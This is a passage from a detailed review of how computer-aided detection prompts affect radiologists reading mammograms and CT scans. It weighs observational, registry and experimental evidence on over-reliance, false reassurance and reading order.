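Hartswood, Procter and other researchers later observed British readers using ImageChecker. They watched for about a month in total, partly during a trial and partly in everyday screening, and reviewed the sessions on video. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports much the same behaviour as with PROMAM. One reader said she probably would not have recalled a woman with dense breasts without the prompt, but now probably would. Others treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. With experience, the readers formed an idea of what the software would mark, and read with that in mind.

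In the same paper, Alberdi and colleagues thought it plausible that prompts also made readers pay less attention, but they found no evidence of this in the trial or in two follow-up experiments. The lack of findings is weak evidence that it did not happen. Observers can watch a reader and hear what she says about the film, but they can't easily tell whether she searches it as thoroughly as she would without the software. To detect a slightly less thorough search, they would need eye tracking or a comparison with readings in which she expected no prompts.

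Alberdi and colleagues also questioned the instruction to ignore missing prompts. They argued that readers may be unable to follow it, and that it may be wrong to ask them to, because a missing prompt carries some information. They suggested giving readers a procedure for weighing that information correctly. This would be sensible if readers knew how the software performed on each kind of finding, but the radiologist who was reassured by PROMAM did not know that the software never compared the two breasts.

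They also suggested changing the software so that departing from the protocol became impractical. A workstation could, for example, withhold the prompts until the radiologist had displayed every image. This could not make the radiologist search carefully. It also wouldn't prevent anyone from dropping a finding the software had not marked, unless the system stored the first decision.

These British observations are the most direct evidence available, but they come from a small number of centres and readers. They may also be a poor guide to American clinics, where most radiologists read alone. In Britain a second human reader normally examines each case and colleagues often discuss difficult ones, so a colleague might correct the mistake of a reader who relied too much on the absence of a prompt. *‘Repairing’ the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) argues that conventional clinical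 trials miss this collaborative side of the work.

### Surveys and reading times

American surveys show how often radiologists used CAD, but not at what point in the reading they looked at its prompts. In *Results of a Survey on Digital Screening Mammography* (2008), 91.0% of respondents who had CAD for digital mammograms said they used it at least 75% of the time. For film mammograms the figure was 76.3%, so nearly a quarter of those with CAD for film reported using it less often. A study that counts every mammogram at a clinic with CAD as aided may therefore underestimate CAD's effect, whether good or bad, because some of those mammograms were probably read without it.

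Reading times are slightly more informative. Ulissey's figures for the Plano clinic imply that CAD added about 15 seconds per case. Radiologists who looked only at the marks would probably have finished sooner than before, so it seems unlikely that those at the clinic skipped their own search entirely. They may still have searched a little less, since a radiologist who spent 20 seconds on the marks and five seconds less on the first look would also take 15 seconds longer.

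Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, note an earlier finding that radiologists took longer to read mammograms with more marks. Their own impression was that this did not happen in practice, and they suspected that radiologists disregarded the marks when there were many. If they are right, radiologists sometimes neglected the prompts rather than going straight to them.

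Total reading time cannot show whether a radiologist searched an image independently before seeing the prompts. A useful log would record when the radiologist opened each image, when the prompts appeared, and what the radiologist had decided by then. Even with such a log, the radiologist might have spent less time than usual on the image before the prompts appeared.

### What happened when clinics adopted CAD

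Most of the evidence about results comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, an American research network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. Of 43 facilities in three states, seven began using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. They interpreted 84,900 screening mammograms before the change and 31,186 after it:

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD |
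|---|---:|---:|
| Women recalled | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of abnormal cells that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. It is usually less dangerous than invasive cancer and often shows up as calcifications, which CAD marks well.

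After adopting the prompts, the seven facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and detected almost no additional cancers. In Plano, the marks had apparently increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%. In the series by Morton and colleagues, they added eight cancers to the 105 that the radiologists had found, or 7.6%. Both of these studies used a sequential design, in which radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them. This design cannot measure the loss if radiologists search less carefully in the first reading, but a comparison before and after adoption can include it. The difference in results is therefore what one would expect if radiologists had begun to rely on the marks.

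This result might also be due to small numbers. The radiologists at the seven facilities found only about 131 cancers with CAD, and the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 3.51 to 4.98 per 1,000. A gain as large as Plano's would have raised the rate from 4.15 to 4.96, which is just inside that interval, so the results show no sign of a benefit but don't rule out a substantial one.

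The FDA had expected second-reader use to raise the recall rate, so the rise in recalls is not evidence that radiologists took shortcuts in their own search either. However, the extra recalls here found far fewer additional cancers per recall than those in Plano.

The mix of cancers fits the suspicion better. At the old rates, radiologists would have found about 93 invasive cancers and 36 cases of DCIS among the 31,186 women. They found about 82 invasive cancers and 49 cases of DCIS. If they had come to trust the software with calcifications and looked less hard at everything else, they might well have found more DCIS and missed some invasive masses. But both changes could have been due to chance, and correct marks on calcifications could have added DCIS without any change in the radiologists' own search.

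Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) reduced the problem of chance with a much larger study in the same research network, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. It covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, according to the Institut national du cancer's summary. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that specificity was lower with CAD, as was the share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without CAD.

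Fenton and colleagues concluded that CAD might have little or no effect on deaths from breast cancer "as currently implemented in clinical practice", as quoted in The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small*. The result applies to the software as American radiologists used it, and the registries did not record whether they read the films before opening the prompts. Clinics where radiologists consistently read the films first might have had better results, but the study cannot show whether they would have.

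Several things could explain unchanged sensitivity and more false positives. The radiologists may have acted on too many false prompts while dismissing the correct ones. Alberdi and colleagues found that British readers sometimes dismissed correct prompts because they could not tell them from false ones. The software may also have missed the cancers that radiologists most needed help finding. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, a British evaluation, found no significant improvement with prompts in its tests and suggested low specificity and poor sensitivity for subtle cancers as reasons. Facilities that bought CAD may also have differed from the others in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove. None of these explanations requires a weaker first search, though one could have occurred as well.

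### The same radiologists with and without CAD

In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a similar comparison of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which radiologists had read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. The study included 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that sensitivity, specificity and the detection of invasive cancer did not differ, but radiologists found more DCIS with CAD.

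Some of the 271 radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was lower with it, as England and Jiang (2015) report in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*. MDedge (2015) also reports this decrease. The result is more worrying because, if CAD had simply had no effect, these radiologists should have found about the same share of cancers in both conditions.

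This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of expecting prompts. Radiologists differ greatly in skill, and comparing each group with itself removes much of that difference. When these radiologists read without CAD, they expected no prompts, unlike the radiologists in Plano. Levman's objection about uncounted cancers cannot explain the result, because uncounted cancers can make an improvement look small but cannot turn it into a decline.

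The comparison was still observational, because nobody randomly assigned mammograms to be read with or without CAD. A radiologist's unaided readings may have come from another clinic, or from before the clinic bought the software, so the women, the equipment and the workload may all have differed. The result also comes from a subgroup in a study that found no overall difference in sensitivity.

If CAD did cause the decline, the likely explanations are that radiologists searched less carefully or that they noticed suspicious findings but dropped them because the software had not marked them. The British readers described dropping findings this way, whereas no observer has documented less careful searching in everyday mammography. The evidence for dropped findings is only slightly stronger, however, because readers can tell an interviewer about findings they dropped but not about ones they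 never looked at.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Making the radiologist read the images before seeing the prompts would address a weaker search only if the radiologist searched properly during that first read. It would not stop the radiologist from dropping a finding afterwards. To prevent that, the clinic would have to record the decision before showing the prompts and not let the radiologist withdraw a recall because a mark was missing, as Hartswood and Procter had proposed.

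### A British trial with a set protocol

The registry results contrast with those of CADET II, a large British trial that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008. It compared a single reader using CAD with ordinary double reading, and the readers followed a set protocol. Both methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but the single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women.

Since double reading finds more cancers than one person reading alone, this result suggests that CAD can help a reader who uses it as instructed. It does not show that the protocol explains why CAD succeeded in Britain and failed in America, because the American registries compared CAD mostly with single reading, whereas CADET II compared it with double reading. The readers and their recall habits also differed. To isolate the effect of reading order, a trial would have to give both groups the same software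 and vary only when the prompts appeared.

A later analysis of the trial, *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection* (2010), compared the cancers that each arrangement found. It reports a trend linking detection by double reading to denser breast tissue, while lesion size made no difference. This suggests that a second person's independent search helped most in dense breasts. Readers in Edinburgh and in the ImageChecker study said they were inclined to go along with the prompt in these same cases, because they could not be sure what the film showed.

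## Experiments on what prompts do to the reader's own search

Clinic records cannot show why a radiologist using CAD missed a particular cancer. In an experiment, researchers can give readers the same mammograms with different prompts, or with none, and see which cancers they miss. The results bear on three easily confused effects. Prompts may draw attention away from the unmarked parts of an image. Readers who expect prompts may search less carefully before seeing them. Readers may also conclude from the absence of a prompt that an image, or a suspicious place in it, is harmless.

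A complete unaided read rules out distraction by the marks, because the reader has not seen them, but it does not rule out the other two effects.

### Unmarked lesions on a prompted image

Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, varied the accuracy of the prompts. Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a monitor, 85 of which contained a total of 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. They read every case in five display modes, one without prompts. In the other four, the prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions, with either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

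The most accurate prompts improved the radiologists' performance. As the prompts became less accurate, performance fell and the radiologists missed more of the lesions in unmarked areas. All seven radiologists showed the same trend. False prompts did more harm to mass detection, while missing prompts did more harm to microcalcification detection. Perhaps the radiologists relied on the software to find calcifications, as Nishikawa suspected of the two radiologists in Plano.

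In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), the same group looked more closely at unmarked areas. A single radiologist ignored everything the software had marked and reported only findings elsewhere. This reader detected 76% of the lesions without prompts, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked lesions with prompts on the screen, depending on the mode.

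Part of this drop may have nothing to do with attention. Software tends to leave the harder lesions unmarked, so if the 76% covers all the lesions, the comparison is uneven. A more convincing result from the study is that the radiologist found fewer of the unmarked lesions when the number of false prompts rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. The extra marks most likely took up attention that the rest of the image needed, since they did not make those lesions harder to see or give the radiologist a better reason to trust the absence of a prompt.

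Experiments with lay people had similar results. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low prevalence search for cancers in mammograms*, found that participants missed more cancers when the prompts failed to mark them than when there were no prompts. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked observers' eyes as they searched artificial images and found that those with prompts looked at less of the image, but missed more unmarked targets in only one of two experiments.

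Lay participants cannot judge a doubtful shadow as a radiologist would, so Kunar's group used cancers that are easy to recognise. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, for example, each cancer was clearly distinguishable once a participant looked straight at it. When participants missed a cancer, it was therefore usually because they had not looked at it properly. We can learn about search from these studies, but not about the cancers that radiologists see and dismiss.

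Fairly good evidence supports the claim that prompts draw attention away from unmarked areas. The effect appears in both radiologists and lay people, and it grows as false prompts become more common. The main weakness is that the evidence from radiologists comes from one research group and very few readers.

### The search before the prompts appear

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection?*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tested whether expecting prompts changes a reader's search. They asked 52 lay observers to look for clusters of microcalcifications in synthetic images. In one condition, the observers searched without aid. In the other, they searched first, then saw prompts and could search again, as in second-reader use. The researchers tracked the eyes of most participants and compared the unaided search with the first search in the prompted condition.

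When the observers knew that prompts would follow, they covered less of the image before the prompts appeared, even though they were following the prescribed order. A sequential study cannot detect this weaker first look.

The effect on detection was less clear. Observers found more of the marked targets with prompts than without, and they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked ones. They may have skipped areas where they would have found little anyway, or made up for the less complete first search after the prompts appeared. Because the experiment used lay observers and artificial images, it shows that prompts can reduce the observer's own search, but not how large the reduction would be in a radiologist with an established search routine.

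*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared different times for showing the prompts, again with lay people searching mammograms. In one experiment, some participants saw the prompts with the image and others could request them. A second experiment compared immediate prompts with prompts that appeared only after the participant had searched the image. After seeing these delayed prompts, participants confirmed or changed their answers.

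Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall without raising more false alarms. This favours second-reader use over immediate display. Both groups expected prompts, however, so the result does not show that the first search was as good as it would have been with no prompts to follow. Participants who could request the prompts did so in only about a third of trials.

Of the three effects, a weaker first look has the least evidence from studies of radiologists. In their two follow-up experiments, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues thought that a missing prompt had probably sometimes made readers pay less attention to a case, but they did not measure how readers searched before seeing the prompts. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, notes in its introduction that few researchers have measured how CAD displays change visual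 search.

### Cases with no prompts at all

The two follow-up experiments are the best-known evidence that missing prompts mislead professional readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, built on the British evaluation in which 50 professionals had read 180 cases with and without ImageChecker. The prompts had made no significant difference to accuracy, and the software had missed too few cancers for the researchers to see how readers responded to its errors.

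They therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 with cancer. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had prompted the cancer correctly in only 10, prompted only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the original evaluation (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician) read the set with prompts printed on paper. The researchers told them to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, but did not tell them that the software would now miss two-thirds of the cancers.

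These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, so the researchers recruited a second group to find out whether the cases were simply hard. Six radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians read the same films without prompts and recalled 68%.

| Cases, by the software's output | Number | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer, prompt in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
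| Cancer, prompts only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with prompts | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no prompts | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The largest gap is for cancers on films with no prompts. Distracting marks cannot explain it, since these films had none. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers had either stopped searching too soon or noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

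But the table also shows that the readers with prompts recalled fewer cases of every kind, including the correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped them. They may simply have been more reluctant to recall patients. The researchers had not randomly assigned readers to the two groups, because they planned the second experiment only after seeing the first result.

Odds (recalls divided by non-recalls) allow a fairer comparison across the rows. The odds of recall were 3.2 times as high without prompts as with them for unmarked cancers, and 1.7 to 2.1 times as high for every other kind of case. If the group without prompts generally had about twice the odds of recall, that would explain most of the table, and only the excess for unmarked cancers would be evidence about missing prompts.

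That excess shrinks further when cancers that were probably undetectable on the films are excluded. Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers put six of the 30 in this category, four of them unmarked. For the remaining five unmarked cancers, readers made the right decision 33% of the time with prompts and 54% without. The difference is still statistically significant, but the odds ratio falls to 2.4.

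A difference between the people in the two groups seems more likely than prompts having made the first group more reluctant to recall in general. In the original evaluation, prompts did not significantly change how often readers recalled either cancers or normal cases. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from its headline figures.

A comparison within the same readers avoids this difficulty. Stephen Taplin and colleagues selected 341 screening mammograms and had radiologists interpret them with and without CAD. Of the visible cancers that the software did not mark, the radiologists recommended further tests for 37.4% when they read without CAD and 30.1% when they read with it, according to Patient Care Online. Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software over their own judgment. He could not tell from the recommendations alone whether they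 had seen these cancers and dismissed them or had never noticed them.

Most of these studies count a recall as correct even if the reader was worried about the wrong part of the breast. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, therefore returned to the original evaluation to examine what readers had written about individual findings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's report on their conference presentation, prompts affected readers' judgement of findings as well as their detection. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, also treated finding a mass and classifying it as separate tasks. A recall decision depends on both, so it cannot show which one a prompt has changed.

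Experiments with lay participants help to separate reassurance from distraction. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), the software put no marks on the mammogram, but a message beside the image told participants whether a cancer might be present. They still relied too heavily on the software when it was wrong, even though no mark had drawn their eyes to another part of the breast.

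These results support the claim that the absence of a prompt reassures readers, and British readers also said so in interviews. It is much less certain how many cancers this reassurance leads readers to miss, because the experiment with the most dramatic result compared different readers.

### How reassuring a missing prompt should be

It may be reasonable for readers to find a blank printout reassuring. In each set of 60 cases from the original British evaluation, the software had marked nothing on one or two cancers and on six to 11 normal cases, so an unprompted case had between a one in 12 and a one in four chance of being cancer. The researchers raised that chance to one in three in the new set. Readers who treated a blank printout as reassuring were applying a rule that had served them reasonably well before this change.

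Few of the 20 readers seem to have noticed the change, though only ten returned the questionnaire. Four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the earlier sets because fewer were distracting.

How much a negative result should lower suspicion depends mainly on how often the software misses cancers. If p is the chance of cancer beforehand, s the software's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the chance of cancer after a negative result is

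p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

When cancer is rare, the remaining risk is close to p(1 − s)/(1 − f). Doubling the miss rate (1 − s) from 10% to 20% doubles that risk, while raising the false-alarm rate (f) from 10% to 20% increases it by only about an eighth.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested whether radiologists use such figures sensibly. The radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from the software's result and its stated false-alarm rate. The rate affected their estimates only when the result was positive. By the formula, ignoring the rate after a negative result is nearly correct. For clinics, it matters more whether radiologists know how often their software misses each kind of cancer. The reader who was falsely reassured by PROMAM about an asymmetry did not know this.

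Giving people better information about CAD may not be enough to improve their decisions. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a warning about the drawbacks of CAD reduced over-reliance on it. But in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, participants made worse decisions when told how accurate the software was. A plain warning that the software misses cancers may work better than an accuracy figure, which people can mistake for a reason to trust the software. Both studies used lay participants, and radiologists might respond differently to either kind of information.

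### Which readers gain and which lose

The original evaluation found no average effect, which could mean that readers ignored the prompts or that gains and losses cancelled out. To find out which, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. All 50 readers had read every case both with and without prompts, so the comparison did not depend on two groups of readers being similar.

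The researchers measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from normal cases as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls both equally often scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then modelled how the chance of recalling a cancer changed with CAD, and used the results to choose cutoffs between easy and difficult cancers and between stronger and weaker readers.

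With prompts, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. That is roughly 32 more correct recalls among the weaker readers and 13 fewer among the strongest.

The loss is striking, but it is based on about 90 decisions, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after looking at the results. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because readers who score highest in one test have usually had some luck and tend to do worse in another, whatever help they get.

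Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. The correlation was close to significant, however (p = 0.08). Without CAD, the six strongest readers had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others. If that 11-point lead was luck, most of the 14.5-point fall would have happened without any prompts.

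The loss also did not follow the pattern expected from false reassurance, which would concentrate it in cancers that the software failed to prompt. When the researchers analyzed the six readers' results separately for correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers, neither group showed a significant effect, though with so few decisions they could easily have missed one.

A more secure finding from the reanalysis is that the software correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. Readers who are unsure about a subtle cancer will therefore often see no prompt on it, and that is when a missing prompt is most likely to change their decision. This also limits how much CAD can help, because most of its correct prompts fall on cancers that readers already find.

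### Correct prompts that readers reject

Readers can also trust the software too little. In *Clinically Missed Cancer*, Nishikawa and colleagues (2012) tested radiologists on mammograms with cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and reported that they rejected many of the correct prompts. Better attention to the marked places would not have been enough to find these cancers, because the radiologists also had to accept that the findings were suspicious.

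The same thing happened in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study in which 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of the cancer readings, up from 32%, and recalled 24% of the normal cases, up from 17%. The software had marked 16 of the 31 cancers, so the 19 radiologists would have made at least 304 correct recalls if they had all acted on every correct mark. They made 248, which means they rejected correct marks at least 56 times, and probably more often, since some of the 248 must have been cancers with no mark.

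Doctors seem most likely to dismiss correct marks when the finding is subtle. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a study of chest X-rays, doctors accepted the software's marks on 78 of 117 abnormalities they had first missed. They accepted 74% of the marks on distinct abnormalities and 55% of those on obscure ones. Experts and non-experts accepted the marks about equally often.

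The size of a prompt may matter too. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled women more often when a mass had a larger prompt, whether or not the woman had cancer. Readers may have been using the software's estimate of risk, which the prompt's size conveyed, or the masses with larger prompts may have looked more suspicious to readers too.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compared ordinary prompts with an interactive system that worked on request. The readers' score for locating masses, a partial-area measure similar to the AUC, rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with the interactive system but did not change with prompts. This fits the idea that many masses are missed through errors of judgement, which a mark alone does not correct.

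A radiologist who rejects a correct prompt loses the software's help, but one who drops a good suspicion because the software did not mark it can do worse than with no aid. The same radiologist can make both mistakes, because someone who has learned to expect false marks may dismiss a correct one and still be reassured by an unmarked image. Adding more prompts would not help such a reader much.

### Test sets with too many cancers

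All the radiologists in these experiments saw cancer far more often than they would in a clinic, and this changes how well they search. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, compared with 30% in the clinic.

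Readers who expect many cancers probably look harder at unmarked tissue and are less readily reassured by a missing prompt. If so, test sets should understate the harm that prompts can do. They may also understate the benefit, because alert readers leave fewer overlooked cancers for the prompts to reveal. Experiments with lay people come closer to the proportion of cancers seen in a clinic, because researchers can ask them to read many normal images. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* used 188 normal mammograms and 12 with cancer, a rate of 6%, which is still more than six times the English screening rate.

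The set assembled by Alberdi and colleagues also exaggerated the harm because the software missed 20 of its 30 cancers. Readers with prompts recalled about 18 percentage points fewer of those 20 cancers than readers without prompts. In the original evaluation, the software missed only 15 of 60 cancers. If the whole 18-point gap were due to the prompts, they would lower overall sensitivity by about 4.6 points with that more typical mix. To make up for this, they would have to raise recall of the correctly marked cancers by about six points.

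## Direct comparisons of the two reading orders in CT, 2005 onward

The first studies in which radiologists read the same images in both orders used CT scans, where a second look takes far longer than in mammography. A chest 30 cm long, imaged in 1 mm slices, gives about 300 pictures, compared with four in a standard mammogram. The radiologist scrolls through them looking for lung nodules, small round spots that are occasionally early cancers and can resemble a blood vessel seen in cross-section. In second-reader use, the radiologist goes through the whole stack, then returns to it to check the aid's marks.

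Stanford University researchers timed three radiologists reading 20 lung CT scans, first without CAD and then with its marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Study reveals radiologists' odd interactions with lung CAD*. Without CAD, the radiologists took an average of 9.7 minutes per scan and found 53% of the nodules of 3 mm or more. The software hid its marks on nodules the radiologist had already found, but checking the remaining marks still took another 3.9 minutes and raised the share to 69%. In the Plano study, CAD marks had added about 15 seconds per mammogram.

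Justus Roos, one of the researchers, considered roughly two minutes a reasonable time to spend checking the marks, as long as checking raised sensitivity about as much per minute as searching did. It fell a little short, adding 4.1 percentage points per minute compared with 5.5 for searching. But radiologists probably find fewer nodules in the last minute of a long search than in the first, so checking the marks may still have been a better use of time than searching for longer.

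Hospitals were slow to adopt CAD for lung nodules. Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, suggested that radiologists were discouraged by having to read each scan twice, first without CAD and then with it. Gleeson and colleagues called the extra step a "time-thief". Concurrent reading removes the separate first reading, but radiologists may overlook nodules that CAD hasn't marked.

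### Lung nodules with the older software

The University Hospital of Münster produced two of the earliest comparisons. In the first, described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Lung computer-aided detection makes further improvements*, Dag Wormanns and colleagues tested two radiologists on 50 scans. Each detected five percentage points more of the nodules with second-reader use than with concurrent use, but the average reading time was 251 seconds instead of 206.

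Florian Beyer and colleagues at the same hospital tested four radiologists on 50 scans, comparing both reading orders with unaided reading. They published the full study in 2007, but AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD shows limited sensitivity gains, finds nodules radiologists missed* (2005) had already reported the main results. The radiologists found 68% of the nodules unaided, 68% with concurrent marks and 75% when they read first and saw the marks afterwards. Their average reading times were 294, 274 and 337 seconds, respectively.

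With concurrent marks, the radiologists found no more nodules than they did without software. Beyer thought that the marks revealed some nodules the radiologists would have overlooked, but that they missed about as many others because they examined the rest of the scan less thoroughly. He gave the example of a slice on which the software had marked a nodule near the edge of the lung but not another near the centre. Two radiologists missed the central nodule when they read concurrently, and only one missed it in second-reader use.

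The reading times fit his explanation. Checking the marks in a separate round added 43 seconds to the unaided time. If checking took as long during concurrent reading, the radiologists spent 231 seconds on everything else, about a fifth less than on an unaided read. They may have checked marks faster while scrolling past them, but even if checking took no time, they still spent 20 seconds less on the scan than in an unaided read.

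A shorter search is not necessarily worse, because a radiologist does not need to search for a nodule that is already marked. To confirm Beyer's explanation, researchers would have to compare how many unmarked nodules the radiologists found in each reading order, since one missed nodule only illustrates it.

Giovanni Foti and colleagues in Verona also reported higher sensitivity in second-reader use, but different people read in each order, according to AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*. Two board-certified radiologists read 100 scans unaided and then, at least two months later, with CAD as a second reader. Two residents did the concurrent reading. The radiologists may have found more nodules because they were more experienced. The residents' sensitivity with concurrent marks was not significantly different from that of the radiologists working unaided, so the marks may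 have helped the residents considerably, but there are no unaided readings by the residents for comparison.

The two radiologists in Verona also reported fewer false positives with CAD than without it. Only adding findings after seeing the marks cannot reduce false positives, so they must have either dropped some earlier findings or judged the scans differently the second time.

In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013) avoided the mismatch by having the same six radiologists read 50 scans in both orders. Concurrent reading took 132 seconds per scan, and second-reader use took 210. Their detection scores, 0.70 and 0.72 respectively, did not differ significantly. The scoring measure is similar to the AUC but also accounts for whether the reader marked the right place. Matsumoto had reached the same conclusion with low-dose scans,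 which are used in screening, and said that reading unaided first brought no significant benefit, according to AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read*. But the 2013 study included no unaided reading, so it cannot show whether either order was better than reading without the software.

### The same comparison with AI

*Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2021) compared unaided reading with concurrent and second-reader use of an AI product. Six readers examined 150 scans containing 340 nodules of up to 10 mm. They found 64% of the nodules unaided, 80% with concurrent use and 82% with second-reader use. Concurrent reading was the fastest at 124 seconds, compared with 156 for unaided reading and 197 for second-reader use.

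In this study, concurrent reading saved time, and radiologists found many more nodules with it than without software, which had not happened in the Münster study. Better marks could explain much of this difference, because a radiologist who searches less carefully misses few nodules if the software marks nearly all of them. This software could also suppress blood vessels in the images, which probably made nodules easier to see during the radiologist's own search. The confidence intervals for sensitivity were 79% to 82% for concurrent reading and 80% to 84% for second-reader use, so sensitivity may still have been a few percentage points lower with concurrent reading.

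A comparison presented at the 2022 European Congress of Radiology also found almost no difference in accuracy between the two orders. AuntMinnie reported that the AUC rose from 0.76 unaided to 0.81 in both. False positives per scan rose from 0.44 to 0.55 with concurrent AI and to 0.65 in second-reader use. The rise may have been larger in second-reader use because the radiologists kept the false positives from their complete unaided read and added a few more from the marks.

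Few other studies with AI compare the orders directly. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, searched for studies of nodule reading with and without software and included seven. They list sensitivity in both orders for only one, by Hsu and colleagues. Comparing the second-reader studies with the concurrent ones would not show how the two orders compare, because the readers' unaided sensitivity ranged from about 21% to more than 73% in the former but only from 64% to 72% in the latter. Of the five studies that reported false positives per scan, four found increases of 0.05 to 1.86.

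The review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* reports that concurrent AI raised sensitivity for nodules needing action by 5 to 13 percentage points but also increased false alarms, lowering specificity by 3 to 6 points.

The most recent studies mainly test whether AI saves time in practice. Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues in Seoul randomly assigned 911 people having a health check to low-dose CT read with or without AI. Yee reports in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* that reading a scan took 187 seconds with AI and 172 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI, radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people and recommended follow-up scans for 15.3%, compared with 32.6% and 7.4% without it. Nobody in either group received a lung cancer diagnosis during about seven months of follow-up.

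Hwang and colleagues suggested that the AI did not fit smoothly into the hospital's image system, and that radiologists may have checked its output more carefully because real patients were involved. Familiarity with the software may also matter. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which AI for chest CT shortened reporting by 25% for chest specialists but by only 2.6% for general radiologists. Hall (2025) describes a study of 366 people in which radiologists interpreted only the scans that the AI had classed as positive, and the average interpretation time fell by just 12%. This resembles first-reader use, but the AI selects whole scans instead of places within a scan.

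### CT colonography

In CT colonography, radiologists look for polyps, growths on the bowel wall that can become cancerous. They have to follow the long, winding bowel through scans taken with the patient lying face up and face down. Steve Halligan and colleagues (2011) had 16 experienced radiologists read every case unaided, with concurrent CAD and with CAD as a second reader. The readings were at least a month apart, in randomised order. Practice and differences between readers are therefore less likely to explain the results than in most of the lung studies.

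Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, analysed 102 of these cases. The radiologists identified 57.5% of patients with polyps unaided, 62.1% with concurrent CAD and 64.4% with CAD as a second reader. Specificity fell from 91.0% unaided to 88.3% with concurrent CAD and 89.0% with second-reader CAD.

To weigh the extra polyps against the extra false alarms, Boone and colleagues calculated a net benefit:

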